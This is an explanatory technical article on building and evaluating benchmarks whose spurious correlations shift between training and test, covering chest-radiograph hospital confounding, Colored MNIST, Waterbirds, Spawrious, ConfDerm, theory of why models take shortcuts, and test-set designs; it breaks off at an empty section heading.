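# Testing confounder removal with benchmarks whose spurious correlations change between training and test

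## What these benchmarks test and why ordinary test data are not enough

Training pushes a classifier to use anything in its labelled examples that helps predict the label. Often that includes an attribute that merely accompanies the label in the collected data, such as the background in a photo of an animal or the scanner that produced a medical image. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or reliance on spurious correlations, and have proposed many remedies. They compare these remedies on benchmark datasets in which an attribute is correlated with the label during training, but the correlation disappears or reverses at test time. A model that has learned the task stays accurate when the correlation changes, unlike one that relies on the attribute.

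### A classifier that recognizes the hospital

The standard example comes from chest radiography. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tried them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. That gap is so wide that a rule which ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.)

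A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, about the same as networks trained at a single hospital scored on new images from that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling the data had therefore hardly improved its ability to detect pneumonia, and the higher combined score most likely came from telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, partly because of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Later accounts, including *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tend to say that the pneumonia model used the token. The evidence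 doesn't establish this, since the heatmaps came from the network trained to identify the hospital, and most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify the hospital without the token.

In this case, the **intended feature**, the property of the input that should decide the answer, is the change that pneumonia produces in the lungs. The hospital is the **confounder**, which is correlated with the label in the training data but should not decide the answer. The **spurious correlation** is the statistical link between hospital and label, which holds in these data but need not hold elsewhere. A **group** is all the examples that share one combination of label and confounder value, such as "pneumonia, Mount Sinai". A **minority group** breaks the training correlation and so has few or no training examples; "pneumonia, NIH" had 1,353 of about 154,500 images. Training data with no minority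 examples are **fully confounded**, and nothing in the labels separates disease from hospital. Some current benchmarks are fully confounded. In one task of *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), the hospital predicts a tumour label in 100% of training samples.

In an **unconfounded test set**, pneumonia would be equally common at both hospitals, so knowing the hospital would not help predict the label. In a **reversed test set**, pneumonia would be common at NIH and rare at Mount Sinai. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) swaps the pairings of disease and confounder in this way. An **environment** is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, with a fixed strength of spurious correlation. If the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals were large one winter and small the next, each winter would be an environment.

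**Standard training**, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error over all training examples and is the usual baseline. A **debiasing method** aims to stop a model from relying on a confounder. **Invariant learning** methods are debiasing methods that look for a predictor that works equally well in every training environment. Because an average can hide poor performance on a small group, researchers often report **worst-group accuracy**, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. **Accuracy on the line** means that models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on shifted data. A confounder can break this pattern. When Zech and colleagues widened the gap in pneumonia rates between their training hospitals, scores rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana.

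### The causal graph

```
          hospital
          /      \
         v        v
   pneumonia ---> image
     label
```

The arrow from hospital to image stands for scanners, image processing and tokens. The arrow from hospital to label stands for differences in patients and labeling, not for hospitals causing pneumonia. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that processed the hospital's reports assigned positive labels more liberally. Either would make positive labels more common there.

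Standard training picks up the hospital because disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose an image shows a shadow that is five times as likely with pneumonia as without. By Bayes' rule, the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. At Mount Sinai the prior odds are 0.342/0.658, about 0.52, and the shadow raises the probability of pneumonia to 72%. At NIH the prior odds are 0.012/0.988, and the same shadow raises it to only 6%. On data from these two hospitals, a model that adjusts for the hospital's disease rate has a lower average error than one that does not. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls such reliance a feature and not a bug. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) treats it as a calibration problem, in which the model fits its confidence to the disease rate for each value of the confounder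 in training and is overconfident for one value and underconfident for the other once the rates are equal.

### What "spurious" means

In the strict causal sense, a confounder is a common cause of the two variables being studied. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Cheap treatments are then associated with good outcomes even if both kinds work equally well, because the patient's earlier health influences both the prescription and the outcome. The hospital in the graph above is a confounder in this sense. Selection can also create a non-causal association, without any common cause. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If horror films attract that many only when they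 are excellent, genre and rating become linked in the sample.

Machine-learning papers mostly use the words more loosely. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found the causal definition in 12 of them. More often, authors call a correlation spurious because it fails to generalize (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or is one that a human would not use (18%). Some papers give several of these reasons. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply "confounding" to any feature "that a person would clearly rule out". Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, use "confounder" in two senses. They draw a graph in which a confounder affects both the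 label and a second attribute, but in the experiments they call the second attribute the confounder.

"Confounder" has the looser sense here, mainly because the strict one would exclude much of what people build benchmarks about. For example, doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain. The drain is an effect of the disease and not a common cause of anything relevant, so it is not a confounder in the strict sense. Yet a classifier that relies on drains will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. As Veitch and colleagues point out, whether to count such an attribute as a confounder is a judgement about the intended use. Whoever builds the benchmark has to make that judgement openly.

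The causal structure determines what a debiasing method should aim for. When the disease affects the image, Veitch and colleagues prove that a predictor that the hospital does not influence must have the same distribution of scores at both hospitals among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients. A method that instead makes the distribution over all patients the same at both hospitals may discard useful information, because the hospitals differ in the proportion of patients who are sick.

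### Why a random test set misses the fault

The usual check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it. This exposes a model that has memorized its training examples, but not one that relies on a confounder, because a random split puts the same hospitals, with the same disease rates, in both the training and test data. The invented example below uses proportions from Müller and Berens, with 95% of training images following the correlation. It compares a rule that uses only the hospital with one that uses only the lungs and is right 85% of the time in every group.

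| | Training data | Random test set | Unconfounded test set | Reversed test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital A | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Pneumonia, hospital B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy, hospital rule | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Accuracy, lung rule | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

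The hospital rule scores ten points higher on the random test set, and a larger random sample would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Breaking the score down by group would help, since the hospital rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. But someone must have suspected that the hospital mattered and recorded it, and the test set must contain enough minority examples. A random test set of 1,000 images would have about 25 in each minority group, or none if the data were fully confounded.

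*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could do well on a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data by using shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location, so its score would not show which rule it had learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer correlated with shape.

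Such losses occur in medical data too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports models that did well on held-out radiographs from their own sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems. Kina and Petersen's standard pneumothorax classifier reached an AUROC of 0.995 on cases where drain and disease agree but only 0.226 where they conflict. The second score is far below guessing because the drain predicts the wrong label in those cases. They found that classifiers built on large pretrained image encoders did better overall but also relied on the drain.

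### Why the data need both control and realism

A drop in a model's score at a new hospital could have several causes, because the hospital differs in many ways at once. The Indiana images, for example, all came from outpatients, human curators had labelled them, and only 39 showed pneumonia, which left a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885 around the score. A steady score does not rule out reliance on a confounder either, because the new hospital may have the same one. Chest drains, for instance, accompany pneumothorax wherever doctors treat it.

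Nobody has a full list of the confounders in a real collection. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated inpatient from emergency-department images without error. Zech and colleagues discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one department's images were stored with black and white inverted. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) built ConfDerm, the controlled skin-lesion dataset in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, partly because they could not quantify every confounder in real images.

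In a controlled benchmark the builder chooses the confounder, sets its strength and tries to change nothing else. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, state the idea exactly. Applied to the X-rays, the data distribution is a product of four factors:

P(image | lung findings, hospital) × P(lung findings | label) × P(label) × P(hospital | label)

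Only the last factor may differ between training and test. Setting it to P(hospital), which is the same for sick and healthy patients, gives the unconfounded distribution. Makar and colleagues prove that if the image fully reveals the lung findings, the best predictor on that distribution uses the findings alone and has the same expected loss however the last factor changes. So if a model's loss changes by more than sampling noise, the model is using information about the hospital.

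The confounder is easiest to control in drawn shapes or pictures with an added marker, but results on such data can overstate how well a method works. Müller and Berens tested an adversarial method, in which a second classifier tries to recover the confounder from the network's internal representation while the network learns to prevent it. On retinal scans where the confounder was an artificial image filter, the method raised the AUROC on the reversed test set from 74% to 93%. On chest radiographs where the confounder was the patient's sex, which shows in anatomy across the whole image, it raised the AUROC only from 46% to 64%. Simply oversampling the minority groups reached 90% on the retinal scans and 84% on the radiographs. The two datasets also differ in disease and image type, so the comparison does not isolate the kind of confounder. Still, a test using only the filter would have ranked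 the adversarial method slightly ahead of oversampling, although it was 20 points behind on the radiographs.

Synthetic tasks give the builder total control over the share of examples that break the correlation, according to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), but it is uncertain how far results on them carry over to real data. *Where is the Truth?* (2024), which introduces a benchmark of computer-generated geometric shapes, lists this artificiality among its limitations. With natural data, the builder does not know exactly what the confounders are and often has trouble labelling even the chosen one. Kina and Petersen had to train a classifier to find drains in one of their two collections, discard the uncertain cases and test on only 100 images, 25 per group. Many builders take a middle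 course and select real images so that a recorded attribute follows the label as closely as they want. This controls the correlation they know about but may leave unknown ones in place.

The builder of a benchmark first picks a confounder, decides how to plant it in the training data or select for it, and settles how many minority examples to leave. Next come the test sets, which determine what a fall in accuracy can mean. Standard training and the debiasing methods then run on the same data. Someone must choose which version of each model to keep and how to score it, and choosing with validation data that share the training correlation will favour models that use the hospital rule over the lung rule. The last step is to check the benchmark itself. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds, a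 popular set of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, came second to last on another benchmark, NICO++.

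## Building a confounder into the training data

Before producing any data, a benchmark builder decides which attribute will correlate with the label, how strong the correlation will be, how easy the attribute will be to learn compared with the intended feature, how many minority examples to leave in, and whether each class gets its own confounder or groups of classes share groups of confounders.

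The attribute can be invented, such as a colour, or taken from failures that have already happened. To find real ones, Yan and colleagues trained a network on a public collection of skin-lesion images, computed a heatmap of the regions behind each prediction, clustered the heatmaps together with the images, and named the clusters by hand. They found dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hairs and air pockets. Because a heatmap shows only which regions matter, this method will probably miss an attribute spread over the whole image, such as the patient's sex in a radiograph.

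Papers often give the strength of the correlation as a single percentage, which can hide a lot. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used two image tasks that have since become standard. Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the confounder. CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair, and gender is the confounder. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the training images in each group:

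| Waterbirds group | Images | CelebA group | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Not blond, woman | 71,629 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Not blond, man | 66,874 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Blond, woman | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Blond, man | 1,387 |

The confounder predicts the label better in Waterbirds than in CelebA. In Waterbirds, about 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so a rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right. In CelebA, 94% of the blond celebrities are women, but only 48% of the celebrities without blond hair are men. A rule that uses only gender does no better than always answering "not blond", because most of the women are not blond either. Gender is still informative, since 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, but a model has to combine it with other evidence to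 benefit from it. Publishing all four counts lets readers see this difference between the datasets, which the figures for waterbirds and blond celebrities alone would not show.

The number of minority examples matters too. Minority images make up 5% of the waterbirds and 6% of the blond celebrities, but there are 56 in the first group and 1,387 in the second. *AIM* (2025) also uses Waterbirds-100%, a fully confounded version of Waterbirds with no minority images. On this version, a method can favor the bird over the background only by using information other than the labels, such as what the model learned in earlier training or an instruction that names the bird.

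### Colored MNIST: painted digits

Colored MNIST comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It starts from MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and turns it into a two-class task:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with a probability of 25%.
3. Paint the digit green if the resulting label is 0 and red if it is 1, but use the wrong colour with a fixed probability.

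The probability that an image has the wrong colour for its label is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test time, so the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the test set. Each training environment has 25,000 images and the test set has 10,000, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

The label noise in step 2 makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than the digit. Predictions based on the digit are right 75% of the time, even if every digit is recognised perfectly, while predictions based on colour are right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. When the two predictions disagree on the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule for that data uses colour alone. Its accuracy is 85% in training and 10% at test.

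Standard training came close to it, scoring 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% at test. The extra 2.4 points in training suggest that the network also memorized some individual images. A network that saw only grayscale digits reached 73.0% at test, and the invariant learning method that the dataset was built to demonstrate reached 66.9%.

The builder controls everything that connects colour to label. Colour is assigned at random given the label, so handwriting style is unrelated to colour among images with the same label. But a model can still fail for two reasons that are hard to separate: colour is easy to learn, and the label noise means that colour carries information about the label that the digit lacks. Because of that extra information, standard training would favour colour even if digits were equally easy to learn. To study ease of learning alone, the builder would need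 to leave out the label noise.

Colour in this dataset is an effect of the label, so it is not a confounder in the strict causal sense. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) introduces three new versions with different causal structures. In the first, the label influences the colour. In the second, the label and colour share a cause. In the third, the colour is random and the correlation comes from selecting which images to keep. The first and third versions have the same correlation strengths (90%, 80% and 10% in the three environments). In the third, however, the probability of each label given the image is the same in every environment, so the best predictor in training is also the best at test. In the first, that probability changes between environments, and the best predictor in training fails at test.

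### Waterbirds: real birds on borrowed backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and everything else as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. The validation and test sets divide each class equally between water and land backgrounds.

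A network trained in the standard way fitted all 4,795 training images, including those from the minority groups. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

Pasting breaks any link between a bird and the place where it was photographed. Every bird is cut out and pasted the same way, so the seams should not reveal the class, although they do make the pictures unlike ordinary photographs. But landbirds make up 77% of the training images, so a waterbird on land belongs to the rarer class and also has the wrong background. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) cites evidence that simply balancing the classes removes most of the difficulty of both Waterbirds and CelebA. If so, part of what looks like reliance on the background is a preference for the more common class. Seas and lakes also tend to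 be blue and forests green, so we can't tell from a low score whether a model has learned "water" or "blue".

### Spawrious: generated dogs

Lynch and colleagues wanted realistic images, more than two classes and several levels of difficulty. Their dataset, Spawrious, has four dog breeds and six backgrounds. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, using prompts that specified a fur colour, breed, pose, location and time of day. Because the model sometimes left out the dog, they ran an image-captioning model on each picture and kept only those whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". Spawrious contains 152,064 images, with 3,168 for each combination of breed and background in a dataset.

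The dataset comes in two forms. In the one-to-one form, each breed has its own background. In the many-to-many form, a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. These are the "easy" versions of both:

| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: environment 1 | Many-to-many: environment 2 | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert | dirt | dirt | jungle | snow, beach |
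| Dachshund | jungle | snow | jungle | dirt | snow, beach |
| Labrador | dirt | desert | snow | beach | dirt, jungle |
| Corgi | snow | jungle | beach | snow | dirt, jungle |

In the one-to-one form, 97% of each breed's images have the background listed in the table in one training environment, and 87% do in the other. The remaining images show the dog on a beach, whatever its breed. These beach images don't contradict the shortcut, whereas a landbird on water in Waterbirds does. In the easy version, for example, every training image with a jungle background shows a dachshund, and the beach images only show that a dachshund can appear elsewhere.

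The many-to-many form has no such exceptions. Across both environments, every image with a dirt or jungle background shows a bulldog or a dachshund, but either breed can appear on either background. A model therefore has to learn something about the dogs to tell the two breeds apart, but it can still use the background to narrow the choice to that pair. A model that does this gets every test image wrong, because the test set swaps the backgrounds between the pairs of breeds.

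With standard training, a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) scored between 65.7% and 72.2% on the three one-to-one datasets, and 72.5%, 51.4% and 47.0% on the many-to-many datasets. Random guessing would score 25%, so the network had learned a good deal about the dogs even in the hardest case.

Lynch and colleagues chose the pairings of breed and background for each difficulty level by trying random combinations and seeing how well standard training did. They offer no theory of why some pairings are harder. Because "hard" means hard for standard training, comparisons on those datasets may favour the alternatives.

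The generator is the main thing the builders do not control. The prompt specifies the breed, location, pose and time of day, but the generator may draw a corgi differently in snow than in the jungle. The label is the breed named in the prompt, and the word "dog" in a caption does not confirm that the dog is a corgi.

### ConfDerm: real images, sorted

Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm from 3,576 real images of skin lesions, without adding anything to them. They took the images from two public collections, ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020, and sorted them into five datasets, one for each artefact they had found. The task in each is to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from benign lesions. In the dark-borders dataset, every benign training image has a dark border, but no benign test image does. The melanoma images were apparently selected at random. In the other four datasets, rulers and hairs accompany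 benign lesions, while dark corners and air pockets accompany melanoma. The classes are balanced.

Since only one class is sorted, a missing artefact is more informative than a present one. Some melanomas may have dark borders by chance, but a training image without a border is always a melanoma. A model that relies on this will classify a benign test lesion as a melanoma because the image has no dark border.

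The scores for dark corners show the expected pattern. An ordinary network was right on 60.9% of all test images but on only 23.5% of the melanomas, which no longer had dark corners. With balanced classes, that implies an accuracy of about 98% on benign lesions. With air pockets, overall accuracy was similar at 60.6%, but the network was right on 55.8% of melanomas, which implies about 65% on benign lesions. This network was poor at both classes, so something other than the artefact probably caused much of the loss, possibly the small number of images. The experiment has no comparison network trained on the same number of unconfounded images, which would have separated the artefact's effect from the general difficulty of the task.

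Sorting images by an artefact also sorts them by anything correlated with that artefact. If one clinic photographs lesions with a ruler and another does not, sorting the images by whether a ruler is visible also separates them by clinic, camera and patient population.

In all four constructions, the confounder comes from the same set of attributes throughout training. In ConCon, the dataset of generated shapes from *Where is the Truth?*, the confounder changes from task to task. An image is positive if it contains a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, every positive image also contains a blue object and no negative image does. The confounder is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

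In the "disjoint" version, each confounder appears only in its own task, so the rule "blue or metal or large" solves all three. In the "strict" version, metal objects can appear in the negative images of the blue task, so that rule fails. A model trained on all the strict tasks together can learn the real rule, but one trained on them one after another may not, even if it keeps all the earlier images.

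### Why a model takes the shortcut in an easy task

The label noise in Colored MNIST explains why a model would use colour. It is less clear why a model would use the background in Waterbirds, since the bird determines the label and the background is wrong 5% of the time. A common explanation is that backgrounds are easier to learn than birds. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that models use the confounder even in tasks that rule out this explanation, where the intended feature predicts the label perfectly and a linear rule can use it to separate the classes.

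Suppose each example consists of two numbers. The intended feature x is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The confounder s is also +1 or −1 and equals the label 95% of the time. A linear classifier computes the score wx + vs and predicts its sign. The maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here it sets w = 1 and v = 0, so it ignores the confounder even though the correlation is strong. A positive v would lower the scores of the examples where s differs from the label, and w would have to grow to make up for it.

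Real intended features consist of many numbers, such as the pixels of a digit, and fitting more examples takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and suspect that larger samples contain more unusual examples. A classifier now has two ways to fit the data. It can use the intended feature for every example, which takes weights of total size W_all. Or it can let the confounder handle the majority and use the intended feature mainly to correct the minority, which takes weights of size W_min plus a weight on the confounder. The gap between W_min and W_all is the **geometric skew**. With few minority examples the gap is wide, and the second way needs smaller weights overall. For a confounder with values of ±1, the weight v on it satisfies

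1 − 2√(W_min / W_all) ≤ v ≤ W_all / W_min − 1

If W_min is 4% of W_all, v is at least 0.6. Reversing the confounder then lowers an example's score by 2v, which is at least 1.2, so an example that had a score of 1 is misclassified. If W_min is 95% of W_all, v is at most about 0.05, and the reversal has little effect on the score.

The **statistical skew** comes from the training process and affects even the two-number example. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss. At the start, every example has about the same loss and pulls on the weights equally hard. If a share p of the examples follows the correlation, the net pull on v is proportional to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p is 95% and zero when p is 50%. Later steps have to undo this, but by then the losses are small and the pull is weak. For data without geometric skew,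 the confounder's contribution relative to that of the intended feature has an upper bound proportional to

ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t

where t is the training time. Going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only halves the bound.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated the two skews in an experiment with neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, one with a confounder that agreed with the label and one with a confounder that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged, because a classifier that fits an image also fits its copies. Networks trained on the ten-to-one data still relied more on the confounder, for both digits and photographs.

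The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account, although their experiments were not designed to test it. After one pass through the data, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images, which is consistent with the network learning the correlation first. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy was 100% on the training images and 60.0% on the test images. The network had fitted the minority training images but still often misclassified new images from the same group.

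A builder can change the two skews separately. Copying minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes the statistical skew but not the geometric one. Adding new minority examples reduces both. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on simple tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect realistic data to produce other kinds of failure.

### Which of two features a model learns

In 2026 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, measured how features compete when the training data are fully confounded. They took 37 features of text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English and code or prose. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could fill a grid like this one:

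| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | training, class X | test |
| **English** | test | training, class Y |

The two features always predict the same label in the training cells and different labels in the test cells, so the classifier's test answers show which feature it learned. Each pair was also run with the training and test cells swapped, for example by training on Spanish prose and English code, for a total of 1,326 comparisons.

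A language model wrote most of the passages. One type of classifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with all of its weights fine-tuned on the task. The other was a probe, a linear classifier trained on the unmodified model's internal activations, averaged over the passage.

To measure each contest between features A and B, the researchers took the classifier's log-odds for the answer that A implies over the answer that B implies, averaged over both test cells. They then gave each feature a single score, its **feature strength**, similar to a chess rating. They chose the scores so that the difference between two features' strengths was as close as possible to the measured result. To test the scores, they left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs, and predicted the missing result. They predicted the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning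 and 96.5% with probes.

Some of the strongest features apply to a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. One classifier was fine-tuned to separate false, emotional passages from true, unemotional ones. It grouped an unemotional passage with the true ones although every sentence in it was false. Training a lie detector on lies and truths that also differ in style is therefore likely to produce a style detector. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, gave more weight to the weak features after fine-tuning, especially harmfulness.

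Fine-tuned classifiers usually relied more on the intended feature when the prompt named it, for example by telling them to classify a passage by how many specific figures it uses. However, they relied less on some of the strongest features when the prompt named those. Naming the feature had little effect on probes. A benchmark builder should report the exact prompt, since its wording can change which feature a language model learns from the same examples.

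A feature's strength also depends on the training method and, for a few pairs, on the direction of the correlation. The rankings for probes and fine-tuning agreed only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.63. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but with the pairing reversed it learned confidence. Results were unstable when the two features were closely matched, and about 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly everything.

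Minority examples also had an effect, and their number mattered more than their percentage. Adding one whole test cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, led the classifier to follow that feature in the remaining cell for 69% of pairs. This intervention consistently failed when one feature was much stronger than the other. A useful confounder is therefore clearly stronger than the intended feature, but still weak enough for a reasonable amount of contrary evidence to overcome.

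An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. They are most worried about the generated passages. The main prediction rates come from pairs of the same 37 features, so they do not measure how well the method would work for a new feature that has not yet competed with any other.

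### Checks on the finished data

The labels should be checked first, especially in generated data. The Redwood researchers had a second language model judge each feature separately, using that feature's definition, which is stricter than looking for "dog" in a caption. But a labelling model can rely on the confounder too, for instance by calling any dog in the snow a husky. Such errors would be concentrated in the minority groups, where a few wrong labels do the most damage. A person should therefore check a sample from every group, and can check every image in a group of only 56.

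The next check is for other attributes that correlate with the label. The Redwood researchers drew the topics for both classes from the same pool so that topic would not predict the class. They matched passage length in the test cells but not in the training cells, which left length as a possible third cue. Length seems to have done little harm, since it predicted the winning feature 53% of the time, and topic and paragraph layout did so 50% of the time. A builder can run a similar check by training a simple classifier on length, brightness or file size alone and seeing whether it predicts the label.

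Matching the classes on obvious attributes may not remove every spurious correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. A network trained on these images still lost at least 20% of its accuracy when every test image was green. They traced the loss to a hidden correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

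A stricter check is to edit the examples to confirm that a link is spurious. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) does this for AI agents that store records of past tasks and consult them later. In the records from one of its datasets, a simulated household, going to the fridge first correlates with success (0.62) because both are common in tasks that involve cooling something. An agent that reads these records may wrongly infer that going to the fridge causes success.

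The first test asks whether the type of task accounts for the whole correlation. For numerical variables it uses the partial correlation between X and Y, given a suspected common cause C:

r(XY given C) = (r_XY − r_XC · r_YC) / √((1 − r_XC²)(1 − r_YC²))

In the fridge example, the correlation falls to 0.03 once the builders control for the type of task. The second test uses two sets of edited records, one in which C stays fixed and one in which it varies. If C produces the link, X and Y should be correlated only in the set where C varies. In the simulated environments, the builders can replay a task with C fixed. For conversations and shopping records, a language model rewrites the relevant passage. The builders reject a rewrite if it changes too much of the surrounding text or if a second model finds a contradiction in it.

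A link enters the benchmark only if it passes both tests, and 21,972 did. They fall into three types: links with a recorded common cause, links with an unrecorded one, and links that arise from selection, for example because the memory system selects short records more often. The builders cannot hold an unrecorded cause fixed, so they substitute a related variable they can measure and note the remaining uncertainty.

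For images, the equivalent edit is to put a new background behind the same bird, or remove the ruler beside the same lesion. An expert then checks whether the label still holds. In either medium, a correlation that is no longer statistically significant may still exist if the dataset is small. *The Trap of Trajectory* takes 10,545 of its links from only 81 recorded shopping sessions. Benchmark builders should therefore publish the size of the remaining correlation and its confidence interval along with the test result.

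## Designing the test sets

After settling the training data, the builder has to decide what happens to the confounder at test time. Authors often describe it as "absent" from their test data, but the word covers several designs, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose that each of ten digits has its own background colour in training, and consider a rule that looks only at the colour:

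| Design | What the builder does | Accuracy of the colour rule | What the score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Picks each colour without regard to the digit | 10% | Average performance when colour carries no information |
| Constant | Gives every image the same colour | 10% | Whether the model can tell digits apart when colour does not vary |
| Removed | Deletes or covers the background | Depends on how the rule treats a missing colour | Whether the model can do without colour, mixed with its reaction to the edit |
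| Reversed | Gives every digit another digit's colour | 0% | How far colour overrides the digit |

Assigning colours at random produces the unconfounded test set. Every colour appears in training and only the pairings of colours with labels are new, so a fall in accuracy is easy to interpret. However, the score averages over images where the colour helps and images where it hurts.

A reversed test set has few or no images in which colour and label are paired as they were in training, so it shows the largest fall in accuracy for a model that relies on colour. It should not be the only test, because a method that overcorrects, and teaches the model to predict the opposite of what colour indicated in training, would do better on it than a method that teaches the model to ignore colour.

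When the confounder is held constant, every test image has the same value of it, but the model may still associate that value with a class. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of its validation images of cartons do. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognized 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76.1% of validation images overall. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, the network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

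The watermark is on every image in one version and on none in the other. The version without it shows how much the model loses when the cue is missing, while adding it everywhere shows how strongly the cue biases the model towards "carton" on other images. But the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so most of the 26.7-point loss probably has another cause, such as the watermark covering part of the object.

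The value at which the confounder is held constant can also make the task easier. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) used training data in which every small photograph in a class had that class's own type of damage, such as fog or pixelation. An ordinary network scored 12.2% when the damage varied at test time and 21.5% when it was constant. The paper's debiasing method scored 39.9% and 51.9%, respectively. If the constant condition used undamaged photographs, as the matching experiment on digits did, part of the increase from varied to constant damage is due to clearer pictures in both cases.

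### Why removal can mislead

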